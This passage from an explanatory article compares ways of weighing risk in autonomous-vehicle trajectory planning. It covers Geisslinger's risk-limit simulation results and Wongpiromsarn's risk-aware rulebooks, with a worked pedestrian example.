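Total harm fell by about a fifth as the limit tightened to 0.00001, then rose slightly. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulation, in which other road users do not react. A stricter limit should make the car drive more slowly or stop, which can then cause accidents. In support, he notes that the average speed rose from 8.68 to 8.75 metres per second as the limit tightened from 0.001 to 0.000001. The 0.73 rise in harm could also be due to chance, since a single severe injury can add more than that.

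The limit did not replace the weights. Without a risk term in the sum, the best limit lowered the average risk only to 7.13, whereas the survey weights achieved 3.83 without any limit. A planner that has only a limit ignores any risk below it. When every trajectory is too dangerous, the planner relies on the weighted sum of mean risk, equality and greatest harm, so a designer who adopts a limit to avoid weighing one person's safety against another's would still need the weights in those situations.

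### Risk-aware rulebooks

A rulebook extends limits and priorities to many components at once. In the version by Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, each rule measures violations in its own units, such as metres outside the lane. The designer also chooses a risk measure ρ for the rule, which turns uncertain violations into one number (the average or the worst case, for example), and a threshold γ. A trajectory τ then scores

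$$\max\{\rho(\tau) - \gamma,\; 0\}$$

so every trajectory within the threshold gets zero. Some rules take priority over others, but the designer can leave a pair unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on a rule of higher priority.

For the cyclist, the designer could give a mean-risk rule with a threshold of 3 priority over a delay rule with a threshold of 0. A and B both score zero on the risk rule, and B is quicker, so B ranks first.

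Wongpiromsarn proves that a rulebook cannot produce cyclic preferences. A trajectory is optimal if no other is strictly better. Any trajectory that scores better than an optimal one on some rule must do worse, in some possible circumstances, on a rule that is not lower in priority, so an engineer can give a specific reason for each choice.

She also proves that if any trajectory is within all the thresholds, the optimal trajectories are exactly those that are. But the rulebook doesn't rank these trajectories against each other, so if the designer raises the delay threshold to 15 seconds, A and B are both optimal. "Safe" also means only that a trajectory is within the thresholds, so a mean-risk threshold of 6 would make the fast pass safe.

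Her own example shows how much depends on the thresholds and risk measures. A car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. Slowing down makes a pedestrian more likely to step out, because it looks like giving way. The collision rule measures a violation by the square of the speed at impact:

| Trajectory | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Violation if one does | Average violation |
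|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Move 1 metre out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions has the highest priority, followed by keeping to the lane. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come last, with no ranking between them. If the designer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, it is optimal to keep going. If they accept only a smaller chance, the car should brake hard or, if the lane rule tolerates a deviation of 1 metre, move over. If they instead limit the worst case to 200 and don't tolerate the deviation, it is optimal to slow gently, although the average violation is nearly eight times that of keeping going. Each of the four trajectories is therefore optimal under some settings, and Wongpiromsarn concludes that none is best in general.

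She describes weighted sums as the case where all rules have equal rank. But under his definition, only a rule of higher priority can make up for a worse score, so two rules of equal rank cannot offset each other. A designer who wants to trade comfort against traffic flow has to combine them in a single rule, which again needs an exchange rate between the two.
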